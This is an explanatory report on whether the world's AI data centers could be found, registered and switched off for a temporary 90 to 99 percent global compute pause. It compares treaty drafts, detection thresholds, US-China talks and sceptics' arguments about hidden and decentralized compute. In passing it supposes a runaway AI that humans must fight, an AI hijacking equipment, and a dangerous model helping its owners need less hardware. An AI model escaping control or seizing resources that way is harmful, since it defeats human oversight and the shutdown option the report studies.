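# Could the world's AI data centers be found and registered well enough for a temporary global compute pause?

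## The proposal and what it would require

A compute pause is a temporary, deliberate cut in the computing power available worldwide for artificial intelligence. In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed that the world develop the ability to carry one out if AI became dangerous. The pause would take 90 to 99 percent of available compute out of use for one to two years while people prepared. Hardware has to be found before it can be switched off, so the proposal depends on where the chips are, who owns them and how few of them a determined developer needs. Could inspectors find and register enough of the world's AI data centers for such a cut to work, and how much would it then slow the most capable AI?

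### Chips, clusters and units

Most serious AI work runs on AI accelerators, chips built for the purpose and housed in data centers. Nvidia's data-center GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. Frontier developers, the companies working on the most capable models, wire thousands of accelerators together into a cluster that works on a single job. That job may be training, which means spending weeks or months adjusting a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. It may also be inference, which means running the finished model to get outputs. The same chips can usually do either, which complicates any rule that forbids one and allows the other.

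A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and an H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware that matches this speed, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. At full speed, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents performs about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP in a day, and a cluster of 1,000 takes ten days to do the same. A regulator could therefore set both a registration threshold, the cluster size above which owners must declare their hardware, and a training threshold, the total FLOP above which a training run needs permission or breaks the law. A cluster below the registration threshold can still exceed the training threshold if it runs for long enough.

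### Buterin's "soft pause"

The idea takes up only a few paragraphs of a much longer essay, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), which defends Buterin's program of "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". This amounts to speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power, instead of slowing technology in general. Critics in AI safety had answered that this was fine given half a century, but that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three years after that, so someone also has to slow the dangerous work. Buterin found this the most compelling objection he had received, and asked what regulation he would support if the risk was high and the time as short as five years.

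His first answer was legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI, and perhaps for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks on its way to doing harm. He would turn to the compute cut if persuaded that liability was not "muscular" enough. To carry it out, he pointed to existing proposals for registering AI hardware and verifying its location, and sketched a more advanced variant in which chips stop working unless international bodies sign for them every week. The cut would apply to industrial-scale hardware but not to consumer hardware. He clearly thinks that one to two years would be very valuable, since he says a year in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency, although he also writes that their value "should not be overstated".

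Limiting hardware appealed to Buterin partly because rules about models had become outdated so quickly. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained V3, which Buterin rated as state of the art, for about $6 million, and models like OpenAI's o1 began to shift costs from training to inference. He argues that AI quality has depended heavily on compute through several generations, most of all in the early versions of a new paradigm, so a ten- to hundredfold cut in compute could decide whether a runaway AI beats the humans trying to stop it. But if $6 million buys a state-of-the-art model, then a smaller amount of hardware is worth worrying about, and even a cut of 90% to 99% may leave plenty.

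His other reasons are political. Developers lose little from a pause button that nobody has pressed. Because he would settle for 90 to 99 percent, and for industrial hardware, nobody would have to put spy chips in consumer laptops or force harsh measures on small countries. The limit would also apply to everybody equally. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then more or less force China to sign a limit on its hardware. Buterin thought this could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralized power. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) also rejects a plan under which safety-minded labs race ahead, pause among themselves at the brink and release a safe AI just before their rivals catch up. That pause would bind only a few companies, whereas his 2025 proposal would bind every owner of industrial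 hardware.

Buterin calls liability and the hardware pause "temporary stopgaps", because whatever a supercomputer can do at one date, a laptop will probably do about five years later. If that rule holds, a two-year pause that begins when a dangerous capability first appears on a supercomputer would end about three years before the capability reaches laptops. The gap would be longer if the pause also slowed research that helps models need less computing power to run. He wants the time used to build defenses against hacking, engineered plagues and AI-driven persuasion.

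In December 2025 Buterin returned to the idea in response to US Senator Bernie Sanders, who had called for a moratorium on building large AI data centers. Basu reports in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI Data Centres* that Buterin would rather have policymakers and engineers build an emergency "pause button" that could cut compute by 90 to 99 percent than slow AI now. He also wanted the debate to distinguish huge data centers from smaller or decentralized systems.

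Sanders's moratorium would stop new data centers but leave all existing ones running, while Buterin's button would allow construction until an emergency and then take most of the stock of chips out of use. The moratorium has won political support more readily, much of it from local officials worried about land, water and electricity bills. In February 2026, Sanders's *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* cited Denver, whose mayor had just announced a citywide moratorium. By August, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was leading a moratorium bill in the House, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

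One critic told Buterin that a cut of this size was naive without military enforcement, and that such enforcement was not going to happen. Coinlive reports that Buterin agreed the task was daunting but thought it less difficult than other pauses, because enforcement is built into the hardware and the critical decisions are made before the dangerous period begins. This defense is weaker for a pause built on registration, because someone would still have to go and turn the machines off during the dangerous period.

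### Ninety percent of what?

Buterin's phrase "worldwide available compute" could mean AI accelerators or all computing, including phones and office servers. The difference matters because he also exempts consumer hardware. If consumer devices make up more than a tenth of all computing, even shutting down all industrial hardware would not cut that total by 90 percent. The safer reading is that the total means AI accelerators, in which case the world's gaming PCs would be additional to whatever compute remains after the cut.

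He also doesn't specify when the stock would be measured. Suppose that 20 million H100-equivalents exist when the register opens and 40 million when the emergency comes. A 90 percent cut from the later figure would leave 4 million running, a fifth of the original stock. Cutting to a tenth of the original stock would mean switching off 38 million, or 95 percent of the later figure. Factories would also keep producing chips during a two-year pause, unless somebody halted production or made sure the new chips stayed unused.

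Reducing "available" compute suggests switching machines off. A milder version would only bar affected data centers from training and let them keep serving existing models to customers. That would be much less disruptive for everyone who relies on those models, but it would hardly reduce available compute, because the chips would stay powered, networked and ready for a training job. Inspectors would also have to check what the machines are computing, not just whether they are on. The milder version also fits poorly with Buterin's observation that costs are moving toward inference, and with his fear of a runaway AI, which would need machines to run on.

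### Cutting the total and stopping the frontier

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, citing the research group Epoch AI. Chips differ in speed, but this report treats the stock as approximately 20 million H100-equivalents. Residual compute is everything still usable during a pause, whether exempt, permitted or hidden. A 90 percent cut would leave 2 million H100-equivalents, and a 99 percent cut would leave 200,000. For scale, Koopmanschap and Barten equate a facility drawing 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

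| | H100-equivalents in use | Combined speed (FLOP/s) | Equal to this many 10-megawatt facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 20 million | 2 × 10²² | 2,000 |
| After a 90 percent cut | 2 million | 2 × 10²¹ | 200 |
| After a 99 percent cut | 200,000 | 2 × 10²⁰ | 20 |

A 99 percent cut, the top of Buterin's range, requires a much more complete register than a 90 percent cut, the bottom. The size of the cut is the share of the stock that is registered multiplied by the share of registered chips that are switched off. If 95 percent of the stock is registered, a 90 percent cut can leave about one registered chip in nineteen running, for example in hospitals or power grids. If 99 percent is registered, it can leave one in eleven. A 99 percent cut with 99 percent registered allows no exceptions. Rodriguez and Cox summarize a proposal called Plan A, under which countries would regulate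 their own AI companies and verify what the others were doing. They put the share of AI-relevant compute in large data centers that owners could declare at about 99 percent. If that is right, both of Buterin's targets are attainable on paper, but the stricter one only if all of that compute is registered and switched off.

The percentage leaves out how the remaining chips are arranged, though, and for some purposes the arrangement matters more. One pause could leave 2 million H100-equivalents running, spread over 20,000 sites with 100 each. Another could shut down everything except one undeclared cluster of 200,000. The second pause is stricter by Buterin's measure because it leaves a tenth as much compute, but it may well be worse at preventing a new and more dangerous model. The undeclared cluster might be able to train such a model, while no single small site has much chance of doing so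 unless the owners manage to pool their machines over the internet (decentralized training).

Cutting total compute by 90 percent and stopping frontier training are different goals. The first can be met despite many small leaks, provided they add up to less than a tenth of the stock. A single large leak could be enough to defeat the second, and how large it would have to be depends on how much hardware a frontier training run needs. Buterin has reasons for both goals. When he imagines people fighting a runaway AI, the total matters because it limits how many copies of the AI can run and how fast. His hope for a slower transition and time to prepare depends instead on whether anyone, anywhere, is still training the next model.

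According to Rodriguez and Cox, a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent projects under Plan A. This is less reassuring in a compute pause, because most of the transparent projects would have stopped and any progress by a covert project would narrow their lead.

### Finding, tracking and guarding the chips

Whichever goal it serves, a scheme of this kind has to find the chips that already exist, track new ones as they leave the factory, and stop the owners of registered chips from misusing them. Koopmanschap and Barten divided the task this way in July 2026, writing for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit. They start from the principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control.

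Owners would first declare the chips they have when the agreement takes effect, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect these declarations to cover most existing chips. Detection targets hidden compute, meaning AI hardware above the registration threshold that its owners never declared and nobody has found. They consider detection complete only when no facility above the threshold remains unknown. Tracking succeeds when all new chips that could contribute to a violation end up in monitored facilities. Successful tracking also makes detection much easier, because if no new chips leak, inspectors only have to search for a fixed quantity of chips that already existed when the agreement took effect.

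Guarding the registered chips succeeds if no monitored facility breaks the agreement, which is easier to ensure when all computing must stop than when some may continue. For a complete shutdown, inspectors can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. If some work is allowed, they need tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and ways of rerunning a declared job to check that the owner described it truthfully. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the last resort that makes guarding the chips feasible even if the more sophisticated methods disappoint. Any chips left running under an exemption would still require those methods.

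All of these tests are strict and suited to stopping frontier training. They allow no failures above the threshold, whereas a 90 percent cut could be achieved despite quite a few.

As developers learn to do more with less hardware, a dangerous training run fits into a smaller facility and the threshold has to come down, which affects some of the tasks more than others. Koopmanschap and Barten ask at what size each kind of enforcement stops working, which they call its breaking point. They expect guarding and tracking to remain possible, at rising cost, because inspectors can monitor chips individually and only a handful of factories make them. Finding would fail first, because satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones, which look more like ordinary buildings and are hidden among far more buildings of similar size. Yet the eight proposals for international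 agreements that they compared focus more on guarding chips already under control than on tracking or finding the rest. Their assessment is purely technical and covers only AI accelerators. It leaves out consumer chips, as well as law, commerce and national sovereignty, any of which could prevent inspectors from entering a facility.

The falling threshold is especially awkward for a standby capability because nobody knows how long it will have to remain ready. A register of every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents might be adequate when it opens but too coarse by the time of an emergency. Lowering the threshold then would mean searching for thousands of smaller facilities whose owners had never had to declare anything.

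## The case that a compute pause can be enforced

People who think governments could enforce a compute pause argue that a few governments and companies could stop most frontier work by controlling the hardware. Anyone with a laptop can write a computer virus, but a frontier developer has to buy thousands of accelerators from a few suppliers and house them in large buildings that draw a lot of power.

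In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that inspectors could verify limits on training because AI chips are "expensive and specialized" and frontier developers need thousands of them. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer can estimate in advance how much computation (in FLOP) a training run will use. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) add that hardware controls work before a dangerous model exists. They want to make dangerous development "not only illegal but logistically and technically infeasible".

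### A treaty in draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Their plan is the most detailed of its kind because it includes the articles of a treaty, with a commentary on each. They define superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would stop anyone from building one until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. They describe the numbers in the draft as best guesses.

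The United States and China would lead the coalition, because they are the centers of frontier development and neither would stop without the other. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A couple of years is far too short for a halt meant to last decades, but it is about as long as Buterin's one- to two-year pause. If the estimate still holds, the two countries might be able to carry out such a pause almost by themselves, provided that their own developers couldn't move the work to third countries.

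The two countries would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a technical body under it would keep the register and coordinate inspections. Other countries would have a reason to join because members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but its statehood is disputed. The proposed solution is to copy its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

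Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the registration threshold, which the draft sets at just 16 H100-equivalents, and bring it into a declared facility. It would also submit a register of the chips' location, type and number, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. Governments could check distributors' sales records, interview technicians who build data centers, order owners to report their clusters, and send the police after suspected smugglers. Inspectors working with the technical body would oversee the process. Owners would keep their property. A large data center could stay where it is and be monitored, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

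Consolidation is meant to make the number of sites manageable. The world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would fill more than a million sites if owners split them into groups of 16, but they would fit into about 2,000 facilities of 10 megawatts, or fewer larger ones. The IAEA already monitors over 700 nuclear facilities, so monitoring a few thousand data centers would be a big job but not an unreasonable one. The draft lets the technical body demand further consolidation if too many sites remain, and suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours of leaving an international airport.

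Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth looking for even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. This follows from their goal of preventing even one dangerous training run. If the goal were a 90 percent cut, an old undeclared cluster would matter less each year as the stock grew.

Monitors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making them. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so owners couldn't report working chips as broken and use them elsewhere.

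### What would keep running

Most registered chips could stay in use under the treaty. Companies could keep running the models they already have and develop narrow applications such as self-driving cars and medical tools. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat less than DeepSeek used for V3, with possible exceptions for work the technical body considers safe. Medium-sized runs would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and small ones would need no permission.

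Unlike a cut in available compute, a pause that leaves the chips on requires inspectors to distinguish inference from training. One fairly simple method relies on the speed of the connections between chips. With the techniques of 2025, training needs much faster connections than inference does, so a data center with slow cables could serve an existing model to customers but would struggle to train a new one.

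When monitoring can't rule out forbidden work, the draft requires the owner to power off the hardware and inspectors to keep checking that it stays off. Scher and colleagues treat shutdown as a last resort, but it might be common at first. They think chips secure enough for remote monitoring need another two to five years of development. Until then, each site would need in-person monitoring or have to shut down, so a coalition short of trained inspectors would have to shut down many of them.

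The treaty would also ban research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues dislike this part of their plan, but cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. They put the number of people with the skills for this research at thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Buterin proposes no such ban. Without one, the computation needed would fall by a factor of about nine during a two-year pause at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, unless a shortage of compute also slowed the research.

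If a country openly defied the treaty, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. Consolidation would help here too, because a few large sites are easier to disable than many small ones. The plan partly supports the critic who told Buterin that a pause would need military enforcement. The authors hope the threat would usually be enough.

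Most of these measures have been routine in arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START I nuclear weapons treaty in 1991, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years after it took effect in 1994. The IAEA runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, and the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Scher and colleagues say such examples show that governments can accept these measures, but not that the measures would work for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably limited the number of nuclear powers, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired weapons. A treaty against superintelligence would have to prevent every such failure.

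### Large sites in weeks, secret projects in doubt

Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the large data centers in "days or weeks". The biggest are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. The estimate seems plausible for large sites, but it is a judgment about what agencies could do. Scher and colleagues are much less sure about clusters of a thousand chips or fewer. Consolidating the chips would take longer than finding them, since some countries might have to build new space to house them.

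They mention an alternative timetable that might suit an emergency better. Countries would declare and consolidate sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, and sites above 10,000 in the next 30. If most compute is in sites of that size, most of a 90 percent cut could be in place within 40 days, but owners of smaller clusters would have more time to hide them. Under the ordinary deadline of 120 days, a third of a one-year pause could pass before every country had submitted its register, which is a strong reason to compile the register long before anyone needs it.

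Scher and colleagues worry more about a government that cheats. Each country would search its own territory, so the police looking for hidden compute would work for the same state that might be hiding it. They concede that consolidation may not provide enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own search. They expect the United States and China to each assume that the other is hiding chips.

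Their remedy is to add spying, protection for whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to a site that another country finds suspicious. But under the draft, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections and acts by consensus. This appears to let either the United States or China block an inspection on its own soil. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services.

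In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that large secret state facilities probably didn't exist yet, but might once governments understood how superintelligence would affect their power. They say it is "hard to predict" how successful their measures would be. They also consider a case where leaders suspect a covert project and must decide whether to keep the treaty or abandon it and build superintelligence themselves.

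Leaving the chips intact makes that decision harder. A country that withdrew from the treaty would have data centers ready to use. If the coalition had dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The treaty would keep the chips, despite the shorter warning, so that people can keep using existing AI. Buterin's pause has the same weakness, because a temporary cut only makes sense if the machines are still there when it ends.

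### Standing halts and a standby button

Other schemes differ in how long they would stop frontier AI and what they would still allow. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", a temporary halt to training above a set amount of compute. They combine limits built into the chips, records that trace each chip to its user, and laws on production and export. Their hardware measures include licenses that a chip would need to keep working, much like Buterin's weekly signatures. They admit that some of this, particularly the changes to hardware, is not yet ready for use.

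*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes preventing the development of superintelligence for 20 years while governments build institutions that could manage it. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who leads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, argues for preventing the development of AI that matches or exceeds people across all kinds of tasks. He would limit the compute used to train models and how fast they run, and steer developers toward tools that stay under human control.

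These plans are largely the work of one group of people developing a shared set of ideas, so their overlap is weaker evidence than if several groups had reached the same answer independently. Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their second author, Koopmanschap, also co-wrote *How to Catch a GPU*.

The limits in these schemes would apply before anyone had built a dangerous model. Buterin would instead let development continue and make the cut only if needed. Scher and colleagues object to waiting, because nobody can reliably tell whether the next model will be dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control inference as well as training, and the model may help its owners find ways to use less hardware. By then, chips will also have spread further, and some may be in secret facilities.

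This is a serious objection to a standby button. Even a 99 percent cut would leave about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run a great many copies of an existing model. But Buterin's version deals with part of the problem, because a data center that is completely off can't train or run a dangerous model. His pause would also end within two years, which gives a covert project much less time than a halt of 20 years or more.

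A standby button places little burden on developers until someone presses it, but it would depend on an up-to-date register of data centers and on inspectors who could enter them. Governments would have to agree to both while the danger still looked remote, and keep cooperating for years without visible results.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt AI development. They proposed working up to the treaty, starting with steps to build confidence and let each side see more of what the other was doing. Talks in the autumn of 2026 produced a few modest steps of this kind.

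In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. The discussion did not include export controls on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two governments also held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*).

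The clearest written commitments came on September 26, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington. Both governments issued statements about a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, adds that they agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November.

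On November 10, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same report says President Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

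Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. China's account, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), says Xi called on both countries to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, and presents this as his own appeal rather than a joint promise. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a more general understanding about safety. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI.

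Bessent made the most specific claim a day later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human. It cites only Bessent for the agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

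None of these reported agreements covers a register of chips, inspections of data centers, limits on training or a pause. The incident channel might still be useful, since governments would need a way to warn each other before anyone triggered the pause Buterin proposed. But it doesn't require either side to reveal where its hardware is.

American policy on chips was moving away from what the treaty would require. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. AsiaOne also quotes Bessent's view that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American labs to keep their lead. Under the draft treaty, members could normally sell AI chips to each other, so China would gain access to chips that it can't buy now. Scher and colleagues accept that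 the United States would give up its technological lead, which its government is trying to protect.

Washington would have to concede less for a standby capability, because American companies could stay ahead until an emergency. The United States and China would still each have to give a rival a reliable list of its AI data centers. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

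## The case that too much compute would escape

Governments could probably find and shut down a data center the size of a small town, but sceptics of a pause doubt that this would be enough. Small data centers look like ordinary buildings, so searchers will miss some. Developers may be able to train a model across several of the missed sites, since training no longer has to happen in one place. The compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, so they would need fewer hidden chips each year. Those chips will tend to belong to the groups least willing to comply, such as armed forces and governments that never joined the agreement. A pause would then stop the more cautious developers while the others carried on.

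Different people hold different steps of this argument. Several of them favor controls on hardware, and few conclude that a pause isn't worth attempting.

### Smaller sites that work together

The point about buildings comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, who call control of all hardware above a threshold "a promising way" to enforce an agreement. They think searchers can find most facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if the owners don't try to hide them. If the owners do try, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

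Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that developers' ability to train across many sites challenges some key assumptions of compute governance. They distinguish two cases that people often confuse. In the first, a large company splits a training run among its own data centers, as OpenAI and Google have already done. In the second, many independent owners pool their machines over the internet with nobody in charge.

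During a pause, a company that splits its run still has managers who can be ordered to stop, but a pool with no coordinator has nobody to receive the order and can keep going when some of its machines drop out. Kryś and colleagues worry that such pools would weaken "shutdownability", the option of stopping a dangerous model's training or use. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, haven't removed that option, because running them at scale still requires specialized chips that mostly sit in large clusters. A pool that could both train and run models might remove it. When they wrote in July 2025, no training network was fully decentralized, although some developers were aiming for that.

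But Kryś and colleagues think compute still matters, and they expect export controls to stay relevant for the foreseeable future. The new techniques change how developers can arrange their chips but not how many they need, so a developer with too few chips in total can't make up the shortfall by training across many sites. The biggest companies can also adopt any useful technique themselves.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think fears about decentralized training are overstated. Only around a dozen companies own data centers that could supply a frontier training run, even across several locations, so a government can watch a short list of owners instead of searching for buildings. This is a good answer to the worry that companies will hide from their own government, but a much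 weaker one when the government owns the chips or is helping to hide them. The article also acknowledges that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, needs less communication between chips and so may be easier to spread across locations.

Training runs on computers pooled over the internet remain small. In January 2026, Jack Clark's *Import AI 439* reported an Epoch AI analysis that found these runs were about a thousandth the size of frontier runs but were growing twentyfold a year, against fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI thought they would probably never catch up, but a pause would stop frontier runs from growing while any pool that escaped it kept growing.

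Falling compute needs matter more than any of this, because they reduce how much compute would have to escape for a dangerous training run. Suppose such a run takes 10,000 H100-equivalents today. If the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the same run will take about 1,100 in two years. Searchers can usually find a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they may well miss one with 1,100.

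A sudden discovery that cut the compute AI needs could be worse than a steady decline in that need. One commenter asked how Plan A, the proposal for mutual verification by the United States and China, would cope if a secret project developed a brain-like design that needed far less compute. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* was that such leaps seem to have been rare, and that nothing about the plan obviously makes them more likely. That is reasonable, but a pause would give developers who are short of chips an extra reason to look for such a design.

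### Armies and outsiders

Buterin himself makes the argument about who would keep their chips. He thinks militaries are the most likely to be responsible if superintelligent AI causes a catastrophe. He also expects governments to exempt their own militaries, and the companies that work closely with them, from any safety regulation by default. He raises this as a general problem with regulating AI, before he discusses the compute pause.

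Buterin's solution is the weekly signature. The signatures would not be tied to particular devices, so the international bodies could not authorize one chip without authorizing all of them. A government would then have no practical way to exempt its army. He thinks schemes that force a shutdown by law are much more likely to end up exempting militaries and others. A pause that relies on a register and an order to power down is a scheme of that kind. But chips already in use would not have the signature device, even if factories began adding it tomorrow.

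According to Coinlive, Buterin also told the critic who called his proposal naive that "betrayal" would require making new hardware, which takes months of preparation, rather than secretly flipping a few switches. That would be true once nearly all industrial chips needed signatures. Until then, a government that wanted to cheat could use the chips it already had.

Exemptions could easily matter more than hidden facilities. If governments exempted 5 percent of today's stock for military use, that would be a million H100-equivalents, ten times the size of the largest secret facility that Koopmanschap and Barten say they can't rule out. The owners could also keep exempt chips in one cluster, since they would have no reason to hide them.

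Other chips would belong to states outside the agreement. China's experience under US export controls suggests that such states could still make or obtain advanced chips. Muhammad Amir, who studies international security at Deakin University, notes that within a year of the US tightening its controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making the kind of advanced chips they were meant to prevent, for a Huawei phone. Restricted American chips seem to have reached China too. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) describes a report, sourced to a US government official, that Washington believes the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in violation of the controls.

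The Blackwell case is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it looks. American officials believed that the chips were in a DeepSeek data center in Inner Mongolia, although they weren't sure how the company had obtained them. If they were right, the export controls had failed, but they had still located the chips. A register needs the chips' current location and can work without a record of how they got there. Switching these chips off would still take China's consent or some kind of force.

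Amir doubts that such consent is available. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, he considers a coordinated slowdown at the frontier rather than a freeze on all AI, which he thinks few credible people want. He asks whether Washington would accept a freeze that it couldn't confirm Beijing was honoring, and whether Beijing would stop while American companies were ahead. He thinks nuclear arms control is a good model for the rules but not for enforcing them: "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor."

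That is true of models, but the main proposals would have inspectors count chips and visit buildings. Amir says AI needs data, algorithms, compute and talent, and that all four are spread across the world economy. Compute is by far the most concentrated of them, because a handful of factories make the chips. He is more convincing about trust, since each country would have to slow down while its rival might be cheating. He prefers measures that benefit a country even if its rivals ignore them, such as human control over lethal force and crisis hotlines. These are close to what Washington and Beijing discussed in the autumn of 2026.

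China might also decline to join because it sees no need. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of Plan A, puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and lists the many industries in which China is ahead, from batteries to humanoid robots. If China expects to do well without a deal, it may not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history. One of Plan A's authors conceded in reply that a stronger China would have less reason to sign, but thought that the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

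Even a country that joins can leave. The blogger Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, accepts that large data centers and chip factories are easier to observe than ordinary software development. He objects that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give either government a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. He also thinks Plan A moves much too quickly, from immature prototypes to an account of nearly all the world's AI compute in about three years.

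Friedman cites Plan A's estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were the same every year, it would be about 12 percent over a two-year pause. A standby register would also have to survive the wait before the pause, and a five-year wait would raise the total risk to about 37 percent. These figures are only rough guides, since a pause would require more of its members than Plan A does, while an unused register would require less.

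### Pointless or temporary?

The strong form of the escape argument is that a pause is pointless because enough compute will always escape to defeat it. Buterin's anonymous critic and Amir both come close to this view, though Amir's reasons are political. He thinks fear and competition have largely ensured that the race will continue.

To establish the strong form, a sceptic has to show that the leftover hardware could do something dangerous within one or two years. Figures in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write Plan A, suggest otherwise. The AI Futures Project, which produced the plan, estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5 percent and used them to build the most dangerous military AI it could, the group calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, at least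 five times as long as Buterin's longest pause.

The estimate deserves some caution because it comes from the people who designed the plan. They admit in *Additional research for Plan A* that many on the team had different intuitions about secret projects and that they still have "substantial uncertainty". The estimate also sets a high bar for cheating, which is gaining a decisive advantage. A secret project could defeat the purpose of a pause well before that, by training a model more dangerous than the one that caused the alarm. Still, it is hard to see how a sceptic could be confident of the strong form when the best available estimate is so far from supporting it.

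The weak form of this argument is that a pause works only for a limited time, or only while dangerous training needs a lot of hardware. Many supporters accept this. Koopmanschap and Barten express the limit as a size, about 10,000 H100-equivalents when nobody is hiding anything. Alexander says that once a dangerous AI can be trained on "academic-grade hardware", countries that don't trust each other can no longer make a deal, because anybody could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he adds that Plan A might have to restrict or redesign consumer chips if their production was on course to double.

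Buterin also accepts a version of this argument. Arguing against slowing technology in general, he warns that whoever "cheats" the most will get ahead. He grants that attempts to slow it can succeed to some extent, and counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far, but says "they cannot work forever."

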